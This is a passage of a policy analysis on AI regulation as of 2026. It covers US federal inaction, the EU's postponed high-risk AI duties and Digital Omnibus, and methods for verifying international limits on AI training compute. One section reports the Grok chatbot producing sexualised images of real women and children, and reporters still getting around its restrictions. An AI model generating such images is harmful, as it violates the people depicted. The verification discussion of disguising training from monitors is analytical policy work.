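Another worry is that regulation favours large firms. A compliance programme costing $20 million a year would take 0.02% of a company's revenue if it earned $100 billion and 4% if it earned $500 million. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, argues that companies which think AI is moving too fast can slow themselves down without using Washington to hold back competitors. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, reports that other allies of the president see the warnings as a ploy by the dominant firms. It is fair to suspect self-interest,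 and the established DNA suppliers had similar motives for wanting their rivals to screen orders. But a revenue threshold like California's spares small firms most of the cost. A company that slows down alone may also lose its customers to one that doesn't, and an agreement among competitors to slow down together could bring an antitrust suit like the one against the carmakers in 1969.

### How much of the delay was technical

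Companies can publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers without any advance in testing. Guha and colleagues considered incident reporting practical in 2023. California and New York adopted such duties in 2025 for the same companies and technology that Congress could have regulated, so the obstacle in Washington was a lack of political will. This reflected both honest disagreement about the value of regulation and a dispute over state laws that was unrelated to whether the duties would work.

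Compulsory access for government testers was feasible too. The institutes have tested models before release since 2024, and the Trump administration evidently thinks tests of hacking ability are worth running, since it built a programme for them, though it chose to make that programme voluntary. If Congress made access compulsory, the next obstacle would be staffing, because CAISI is tiny and has no permanent head. The administration could fix both problems if it wanted to.

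The technical objection was strongest against SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers had no accepted way to show that a model was safe enough in 2024, and they still have none. But legislators didn't have to drop the ban altogether. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, so a law could let the government stop a release after such a finding without treating a pass as proof of safety. The Senate negotiators' power to block unsafe models could work this way. The tests for it exist, though companies would dispute which results should block a release.

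The missing piece for a general limit on capability is a way to measure it. In December 2026, two of the companies most willing to discuss a limit could not agree on what it should count, and Congress could not have settled that question by voting.

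## The European Union's postponed rules for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. On 27 July 2026, an amending law postponed them. At the time, most of the standards firms would use to comply were unfinished, and many governments had not fully settled who would enforce the rules.

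### What the duties are and how a firm meets them

The Act classes a system as high-risk based on what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of uses that the Act lists, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. It also gives examples of AI components in products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as equipment for robot-assisted surgery.

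A company that sells a high-risk system must identify and reduce risks to people's health, safety or rights throughout the system's life. Its training and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the company must check for biases that could lead to discrimination. It must also design the system so that a person can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, overruling its output and switching it off.

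To apply the phrase "sufficiently representative", a firm has to decide what gap between groups is acceptable and how big a test has to be, because the Act specifies neither. Suppose a tool for sorting job applications shortlists 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women. American employment regulators have a rule of thumb that treats a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of discrimination. The women's rate is exactly four-fifths of the men's, so the tool would just pass. But if the firm tested only 100 men and 100 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. With 1,000 of each, it would do so about once in 400 tests.

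Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in such details. The European Commission asks private standards bodies to write them and checks the result, as it explained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission then publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a firm following the standard complies with the duties it covers. The EU has regulated products this way since 1985.

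Firms may show compliance without following a standard, but then they have to convince the authorities that their own method is good enough. If no standard exists, makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, must have an independent body assess their system. A national authority must first approve that body, so a missing authority matters more when there is no standard.

Each member state needs a notifying authority to approve these assessors and a market surveillance authority to investigate systems on sale.

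### Why the standards were late

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission moved it to August, and they missed that deadline as well, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act*.

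| | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, then August 2025 | The first took legal effect on 14 October 2026 |
| National authorities | 2 August 2025 | By 17 June 2026, 9 of 27 states had named both |
| Duties for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

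The Commission made its first request a year before the Act was final, so the experts began work while the law was still changing. It revised the request only after the first deadline had passed, and then allowed them two months, which seems too short to finish the work.

Standards for AI were also unusually difficult to write. A standard for hiring software has to deal with fairness, which people define in conflicting ways and which is harder to specify than the weight a lift cable must hold. It also has to apply to products that work very differently from one another.

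The standards bodies' working methods added to the delay. Experts from companies, universities and campaign groups try to reach consensus on a draft, which then normally goes through public consultation and a formal vote. The Commission can refuse to endorse a finished standard but cannot dictate its technical content. Seven of its officials followed the committee as observers, two of them less actively than the rest, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission concluded that it had enough expertise for the final review. It may be right, but its reviewers cannot speed up the drafting because the committee's experts do that work.

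In October 2025 the standards bodies took emergency measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes. A small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the formal vote if the consultation went well. The bodies aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, which was too late for the Act's original date for high-risk rules.

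The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it helps firms organise governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. But a well-run company can still sell a biased hiring tool, and the standards for risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date EN 18286 takes legal effect, about a year after the standards bodies were preparing to open consultation on it. At that pace, a draft of any remaining standard would have to reach consultation by about the end of 2026 to be ready for the postponed duties.

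Outsiders cannot easily check whether companies on the committee slowed or weakened its work, because the Commission said it had no documents showing which organisations the experts belonged to. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large firms dominated the committee. The European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration when it closed the case on 25 November, but it asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent. It announced the request two days later (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

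### Governments that had not named an authority

Naming an authority requires no scientific breakthrough, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most governments were behind schedule on this too, a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. ECO News' *Government misses deadline to appoint artificial intelligence regulator* (2025) reports that Portugal had still not announced its choice weeks after the deadline, and that the Commission had postponed publishing its list of authorities.

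The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine states with both authorities in place on 17 June 2026. Another twelve had named one or had plans pending, and six had named none.

The European Commission can bring a case against a government that misses such a deadline, according to its page *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. In early 2026, while governments were negotiating a delay for companies, Germany suggested giving governments more time too, or a pause before any such case, and Ireland wanted the others to consider it, according to comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026).

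A government can designate an existing agency before hiring all the staff it needs, so a failure to name any agency for ten months looks more like low priority or a dispute between ministries than a lack of state capacity, though some governments may have lacked capacity too.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. An "omnibus" is the EU's name for a law that amends several others at once. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The deal became the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force about eight months after it was proposed, whereas the AI Act had taken more than three years.

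The Commission's proposal, which Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, summarises for Parliament, differed from the final law in several ways.

| | Proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that standards or other tools are ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
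| Training staff to understand AI | Firms lose the duty | Firms must support training but need not guarantee a level of knowledge |
| Registering a system in a listed area that its maker judges not to be high-risk | No longer required | Required, with less information |
| Extra time to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 6 months | 4 months |
| Tools that make intimate images of people without consent | No new rule | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

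Under the proposal, the duties for listed uses would have applied early, from July 2027, if the Commission had confirmed in January that the tools were ready. The final law removes that possibility and sets fixed dates, which provide the certainty that Ireland and several industry groups had asked for. The duties will start on those dates even if the standards are late again, unless legislators amend the law a second time.

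The delay also has a lasting effect because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. The exemption covers every later copy of the same model, so a firm that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the new requirements. Most software changes often, so many exemptions may be short, but companies have a reason to avoid significant changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

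Much of the Act stayed in force. Eight bans, including those on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work, have applied since February 2025. Makers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with a machine, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the extra time for marking AI content does not apply to these disclosure duties.

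The omnibus even strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office now also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect companies' premises, order access to a system, and impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover for each day the company refuses to cooperate. The preamble urges the Commission to give the office enough permanent experts but leaves funding to the normal budget procedure.

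### A repair or a retreat

Supporters of the postponement argue that firms cannot follow standards that do not exist. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, warned of a "compliance cliff" in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026). The timeline supports their argument. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines before the Commission proposed a delay, and a month before the proposal they were aiming to finish by the end of 2026. If the original date had held, the duties for listed uses would have begun with no harmonised standard in legal effect.

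But compliance was still possible without the missing standards. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" to fill in for late standards, and the Commission could also have issued guidance. The preamble to the omnibus acknowledges that both were late too. The rules for general-purpose models began on time without any harmonised standards. The Commission had not requested standards for them by October 2026 and relied on a code of practice instead. That approach is easier with a few large developers than with thousands of firms selling products as different as exam software and medical devices, so the comparison weakens the case for delay but does not refute it.

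Critics see the delay as a retreat under pressure, and they can point to earlier events. The Commission announced its campaign to cut regulation in February 2025, before the first standards deadline passed. In July, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman publicly ruled it out, but four months later the Commission proposed a delay. Either the lobbying or the second missed deadline, in August, could explain the reversal.

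The rest of the package is better evidence of a retreat. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, came from dropping the duty to train staff, a change unrelated to the missing standards. Changing the dates accounted for €68 million to €204 million. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical, but Niestadt reports that some stakeholders disagreed.

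Governments wanted changes too. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the public policy scholar Philip Haynes recalls that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had argued that too much regulation was holding back industrial AI. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a dispute over product rules delayed the final deal, which had been due in late April. The final law removed machinery from the Act's direct scope and required the Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028. This benefits Germany's large machinery industry, though the Act and machinery law did overlap.

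There is less evidence of pressure from Washington. EDF (2026), a European federation of disability organisations, mentions "diplomatic pressure" in its briefing on the omnibus, and Vice-President JD Vance had criticised heavy AI regulation in a Paris speech in February 2025. But the American government presumably cared most about the rules for general-purpose models, which fall largely on American companies, and the omnibus left those rules in place and gave the AI Office more power.

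The delay therefore looks mostly like a repair, although the Commission and governments had helped to create the need for it. Had the standards been finished in April 2025, postponing the duties would have been much harder to justify. Several other changes look more like a retreat, though Parliament and the member states partly reversed them by keeping registration and a weaker training duty. DIGITALEUROPE had proposed putting the new dates in a separate, faster law, partly to gain more time to argue for deeper changes to the Act.

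Some critics think the omnibus did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU only gave itself more time. If this is right, better standards will clarify the duties, but complying with them will still be expensive.

### Grok and the ban on intimate-image tools

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted pictures of real women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and some pictures showed children. On 9 January 2026 X limited the image feature to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said Grok would no longer edit photographs to put real people in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. Reporters still found ways around the restrictions.

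X did this without a new law forcing it to. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's online safety regulator had opened an investigation. The Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. Public anger and existing laws probably influenced X more than any prospect of a change to the AI Act, which was months away.

Apps for making fake nude pictures had existed since at least 2019, but the Commission's November proposal did not mention them. By late February the member states were discussing a ban, and Ireland was asking for careful drafting. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, pushed for a ban too. The slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* list a negotiating position from that spring that would have started the ban in February 2027. The final law brought it forward to 2 December 2026, eleven months after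 the Grok episode. The law does not name Grok, but the timing strongly suggests that the episode opened the policy window.

The ban covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. Nobody may sell a system intended to make such content. A company also may not sell a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble suggests filters, training a model to refuse, and detecting abuse, with the state of the art as the standard for assessing them.

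No harmonised standard defines "reasonable and adequate" either, and legislators did not wait for one. This was easier because the ban covers a narrow kind of output that most people recognise on sight. Many companies already filtered such images, and X had tightened its rules within about two weeks. The harder cases are models that anyone can download and modify, since the developer no longer controls them. Under the preamble, measures need only be reasonable given how a developer releases its system.

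The harm was also easy to see. Victims knew what had happened to them and could show the pictures to a reporter or a minister, whereas a woman rejected by a biased hiring tool will probably never find out about the bias. Hardly anyone would defend the practice, and most AI companies had little to lose from a ban. The high-risk duties, by contrast, would impose costs on thousands of ordinary businesses, many of them European, to prevent harms that mostly show up only in statistics.

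Lucky timing also helped the ban. The omnibus was already moving through Parliament, and legislators needed to finish it before August to stop the high-risk duties from applying. A separate proposal would have had no such deadline. American supporters of chip tracking used the annual defence bill in much the same way.

By 5 December 2026 the ban had applied for three days, too short a time to judge its enforcement. The AI Office should be responsible for Grok, because the chatbot is part of a very large platform. National authorities will be responsible for most small "nudification" apps, and in June six governments had not named any such authorities.

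## Verifying international limits on AI development

The EU's AI Office can order a company to open its systems to inspection, but nobody can order the United States or China to do so. If the two countries agreed to limit AI development, which they have not, each would have to check on the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) set out how the checks might work. Scher and Thiergart wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, and Baker works at RAND.

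### What an agreement would limit

The simplest limit is a ceiling on the number of operations that go into training a model. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare four draft agreements with ceilings between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. The choice matters a great deal to an inspector. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, so N chips need

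time = operations ÷ (N × 4 × 10^14) seconds

| H100s | To reach 10^24 | To reach 10^25 | To reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could be used to break the agreement in a month under the lowest ceiling, but a government enforcing the highest ceiling could ignore a cluster of that size.

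An agreement could cap the number or speed of chips in one place. One draft agreement would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. An agreement could also restrict how countries use their models, for example by allowing wide release only after a model has been tested for whether it helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction.

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's job into four tasks. The inspector must confirm that a country's declared computing produced the models the country says it did, check that those models comply with the rules, account for the remaining time on known chips, and rule out hidden data centres.

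Even a small gap in the accounting of chip time can be enough to break a limit on computing. A data centre with 20,000 H100 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the operator proves what the chips did for 13.5 million of them. The other 0.9 million are enough to break a ceiling of 10^24 operations, which takes about 0.7 million chip-hours. Breaking a ceiling of 10^25 would take eight months of such gaps.

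### Counting chips and guarding the doors

Countries could start by declaring their AI chips. Inspectors would count a random sample, install cameras and watch the exits for chips being moved out. Scher and Thiergart think a register and chip counts would take less than a year to prepare, and jointly guarded exits less than two. Nuclear arms treaties have used similar arrangements. These methods have reached the second grade of feasibility in other fields, but rival states have not tried them on AI chips. Remote location checks would require fewer visits, but Scher and Thiergart expect them to take two to four years to prepare.

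New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. Millions of chips are already in use, and no central body has recorded where they went. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

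### Working out what the chips are doing

Training a model and running a finished one (inference) both consist of basic arithmetic, so an operator could do one and report the other.

Inspectors can check how a model was trained by repeating parts of the training. The operator saves copies of the model at different points, and an inspector reruns short segments to see whether the results match. The saved copies would be among a country's most valuable secrets, so both sides would have to trust the data centre where the training is rerun. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to five years to develop.

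Another option is to limit the data that can pass between groups of chips. Chips training a model together have to keep exchanging updates to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange is 140 gigabytes. Inference sends out only text. If each token takes 200 bytes with its packaging, a group of chips producing 10,000 tokens a second needs a link of 2 megabytes a second. Over that link, one exchange of updates would take 19 hours, and 10,000 exchanges would take 22 years. Scher and Thiergart think existing network equipment could impose such limits within a year, but they warn that training methods requiring less communication could defeat the limits.

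Inspectors could also measure a chip's electricity use to identify what it is doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 while it trained and ran 17 models and did 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of readings, their software told the three activities apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training is recognizable mainly because power use dips when the chip updates the model. Attempts to disguise training reduced detection, in one case substantially, but an improved detector recovered most of the loss.

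This result is better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought an operator could easily fake such signals unless an inspector had first seen the code. But the method is a prototype on one chip, and a state would have years to improve its disguises. With an error rate of 3%, inspectors would also misjudge about 300 chips at a time in a data centre of 10,000, so they would need repeated readings.

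*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway for all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The gateway gives the inspector only a hash of each message, a short code that anyone with the original can recompute but that is impractical to reverse. The operator keeps the originals and must later produce any that the inspector picks, for examination in a secure facility. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999^3200), however much traffic there is.

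The gateway is meant to stop anyone sending the results of secret training out of the building through the cables. It cannot detect the training itself, and guards would still have to stop people carrying the results out. Nobody has built one, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months.

The most ambitious checks would be part of the hardware. A guard processor could be sealed in a case with each AI chip to record what the chip did, and the case would destroy the chip if anyone opened it. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take two to five years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded 20 hardware methods and found that those most useful for a treaty were the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters inside the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new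 chips would then take four more years to become common.

### Relying on people

A large secret project needs staff, and some of them may reveal it. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready within a year. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, gives precedents for both. The US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview a plant's staff. The convention also allows short-notice inspections of any site, though no country has ever demanded one.

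If each person in a secret project independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 500 people has a 92% chance of exposure that year, and one with 50 people has a 22% chance. A government would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower. AI systems are also taking over more of the research, which could leave fewer people who know enough to report a violation.

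| Method | Grade of feasibility in 2026 | Estimated development time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and counts | Second, in other fields | Under 1 year |
| Jointly guarded exits | Second, in other fields | Under 2 years |
| Limits on data links | Not demonstrated for this use, but existing equipment may be enough | Under 1 year |
| Power readings matched to approved work | First | Under 2 years |
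| Rerunning declared work | First at most | 1 to 5 years |
| Network gateways | Design only | A few months for a demonstration |
| Sealed guard processors | Design only | 2 to 5 years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Second, in other fields | Under 1 year |

Cankaya and colleagues made the gateway estimate, and Scher and Thiergart made the others in November 2024. None of these methods has reached the third grade, and a state that wanted to cheat could spend billions of dollars on evasion.

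### How the methods cover for one another

Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat undetected. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. If a state tampers with its chips at the factory, an outside power meter may still show what they are doing. Meters can't detect chips in a building that inspectors don't know about, but a spy or a disgruntled engineer might reveal them.

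If each layer had a 30% chance of detecting a violation, and the layers were independent, the chance that at least one of six would detect it would be 88% (1 − 0.7^6). But whistleblowers, interviews and spies all depend partly on whether the same few people talk. If those three layers provide no more protection than one, the chance falls to 76% (1 − 0.7^4).

Baker and colleagues also expect that a state could evade the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress on them. An agreement signed today would have to rely mainly on inspectors and informants.

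### "Likely feasible", on conditions

Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifying many kinds of agreement is "likely feasible", even at short notice, but would take substantial political will. They take that will as given, imagining a worldwide version of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They are optimistic largely because access can make up for missing technology. If a country lets inspectors read its code, or switches off chips it can't account for, verification doesn't have to wait for guard processors.

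Researchers have identified three main technical difficulties in verifying limits on AI development: better algorithms, training spread over many small sites, and operators who disguise what their chips are doing. Experiments with power readings are encouraging about detecting such disguises, but research from 2026 is less reassuring about the other two difficulties.

Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed limit on computation gradually allows more dangerous models. If the computation needed halved every year, a limit of 10^25 operations would have to fall to 10^24 within about three years and four months to give the same protection.

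Governments could try to restrict the research too, but much of it leaves little trace. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known method could find every cluster that small. But some ideas work only at large scale, and testing those requires more chips and is easier to detect.

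Lower ceilings also make hidden sites more dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most data centres with 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is hiding them, because sites that size use at least about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or chillers that are easy to see. In one test, software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Concealment makes even large sites harder to find, and they could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

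A hidden site of 10,000 H100s would take eight years to exceed a training-compute ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, but only three days to exceed one of 10^24. Governments could therefore verify a high ceiling with some confidence today, but they would have to keep lowering it, and each reduction would make verification harder. If a cheater could combine several small sites for one training run, governments would have to find the small sites as well as the large ones.

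### Koonin's case against trying

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) argues that nuclear arms control is a poor model for AI because limits on AI development are harder to verify. Koonin, a physicist and former senior official at the US Department of Energy, wrote the paper for the Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank at Stanford. Bomb-makers need rare materials and large plants, which satellites and air samples can reveal. AI developers use published methods and commercially available chips, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. In Koonin's view, a country that restrains its own developers cannot restrain those elsewhere, and a company that dislikes its rules can move abroad.

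He also expects states to cheat, since many have missed their climate targets and AI offers military power as well as wealth. Authoritarian states could break the limits in secret while open societies would comply visibly. He expects that voters would not give up better medicine and higher incomes for long.

Large numbers of chips come from a very narrow supply chain, so Koonin's claim about chips is true only of small numbers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the specialised memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a plant for leading AI chips in secret. Inspectors would therefore have something physical to track, as they do with uranium. However, Ansari warns that chip production could become less concentrated before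 the hardware checks are ready.

Koonin also writes that training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster looks just like weather forecasting, and that a developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account". Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is 4.4 million H100-hours, or nearly $9 million at $2 an hour, and the cloud company would have the billing records. An inspector with a power probe could probably also distinguish the training from other work, but this can't be done by satellite. Koonin's objection is therefore much stronger where a state refuses to admit inspectors.

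The point about jurisdiction is a good argument against relying on national rules alone, but also a reason to seek an international agreement. So few countries make the chips that a small group could restrict the supply to everyone else.

Koonin's argument from self-interest is harder to answer, because better instruments would not make a government want to comply. He notes that the historian Niall Ferguson, in another Hoover paper, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Cold War history. Ferguson thinks the AI race is dangerous enough to justify a rapid détente between the United States and China, built on AI arms control.

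Koonin would accept narrow agreements, for example on autonomous weapons or AI-assisted attacks on nuclear command systems, which he expects to be easier to verify. That is doubtful for some of his examples. With autonomous weapons, whether a person approves each strike depends on software and procedures inside a military command, which an inspector would find harder to check than a 10-megawatt data centre.

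### Which comes first, the agreement or the tools

Governments hesitate to accept limits they cannot check. Cankaya and colleagues quote Vice-President JD Vance, who said in 2025 that he did not know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause. But governments have little reason to pay for verification tools if they expect no agreement.

Better tools can make governments more willing to accept limits, partly by making checks less intrusive. An inspector who reads a country's code may learn military secrets, but hashes or power readings reveal much less. Similarly, the gas valve in the invented example gained votes when its price fell, after persuasion had failed to win them.

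*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the cost of monitoring affects whether two rivals can sustain a pause in AI development. They can if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from cooperating. But their stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so a cheater could catch up faster and the other side would have less time to respond. Deterrence then takes more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the pause is worth.

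In Gan's main example, the pause can last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 32 months, and doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. Even 32 months is well short of the five-year pause that one published plan calls for. The exact numbers deserve little weight because the example assumes that uncontrolled development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a government that saw less danger would have less reason to pay for monitoring. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a pause would last longer if countries also limited chip production.

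The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but the commitments described here do not limit how capable AI systems may become. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also planned a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

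Some public money has gone into verification tools. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a 2025 report on guard processors, which Gargiulo and Kulp cite. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the blogger tomsmilton argues that Britain should spend much more on these tools and writes that AI companies and their employees are asking for them.

Governments could use registers, inspectors and interviews to begin verifying a high ceiling on training runs in declared data centres, so the main obstacle is a lack of political will. For a long halt with a low ceiling, they lack both political will and reliable verification tools, so gaining only one would not be enough.

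Even if a disaster made governments willing to limit AI development, the tools to verify those limits could still be years away. Scher and Thiergart think a government that made verification a priority could have minimal versions of many methods in months and sturdier ones in a few years. Ansari cites estimates for meters inside chips that add up to five and a half to eight years, longer than most policy windows last. Governments that wait for an agreement before funding research may therefore miss the window. Early work is comparatively cheap, since a demonstration gateway would cost a few engineers' salaries for a few months. That could be worth funding even if a government thinks a treaty is unlikely.

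## What the cases share and where they differ

In two of the eight cases, legislators set duties before anyone could reliably meet them. In the table, "workable" means the second grade of feasibility, where a safeguard works at scale at a known cost.

| Safeguard | Workable | Required | Cost | Main opponents | What moved it | Technical gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags | About 1976, in large cars | 1984 rule on passive restraints; airbags themselves from 1997 | $364 per car | Carmakers | A Supreme Court ruling and a compromise over belt laws | Danger to children |
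| Exhaust limits | 1975 for converters, 1981 for three-way catalysts | 1970 law, for 1975 and 1976 | $875 to $1,350 per car (2002 dollars) | Carmakers | A deadline in a statute | Nitrogen oxides |
| Nuclear test ban | Late 1960s, above a few kilotons | Partial ban in 1963; full treaty not in force | About $130 million a year | Defence officials and weapons scientists | Fear of fallout, the Cuban missile crisis, the end of the Cold War | Very small or muffled tests |
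| DNA screening | About 2010 | Only for federally funded buyers, in full from October 2027 | Mainly experts' time on false alarms | No organised opponent of a federal mandate | Concern about AI | Dangerous sequences on no list |
| Chip location checks | By 2025, for cooperative owners | Bill awaiting votes | Under $10 per chip for a software scheme | The chip industry | A smuggling scandal and the annual defence bill | Well-funded smugglers |
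| Tests of frontier models | 2024, for particular abilities | Disclosure only, in California (2026) and New York (2027) | No agreed estimate | Several AI companies, investors and the White House | State legislatures | Showing that a model is safe |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Not yet; first standard in October 2026 | 2024 law, with duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | No total; delay saves firms an estimated €68 million to €204 million a year | Industry groups and some governments | A general law on AI | Most of the standards |
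| Limits on AI development | Not yet, though registers and inspections work in other fields | No agreement | Unknown | Governments that fear their rivals | Nothing so far | Hidden clusters and better algorithms |

About eight years passed between airbags becoming workable in large cars and the 1984 rule. For DNA screening, the gap will be about 17 years by the time federally funded buyers must use it. A complete test ban is still not in force more than 50 years after it became feasible.

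Cost explains little about when governments required each safeguard. The airbag figure is $600 to $700 in 2002 dollars. Exhaust controls cost more per car, yet carmakers had to fit them years before airbags. Location checks would add a tiny fraction to the price of an AI chip, but the law still did not require them in December 2026.

### Organised interests

Mancur Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action* gave the standard account of how a few firms can outweigh millions of people. Suppose a safeguard would cost five firms $100 million each and be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $3 billion at a cost of $500 million. But each firm has $100 million at stake, while a citizen who spends an afternoon writing to Congress can gain at most $10, which they will get anyway if other people write. Olson (2008) explains in *Collective Action* that small groups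 can also offer private rewards to members who contribute.

The theory fits the carmakers and the chip industry, and it also helps explain why the insurer State Farm rescued the airbag by going to court. *Olson's Logic of Collective Action*, a review written 50 years after the book, discusses firms that use the profits from an ordinary product to provide a public good, which is roughly what State Farm did.

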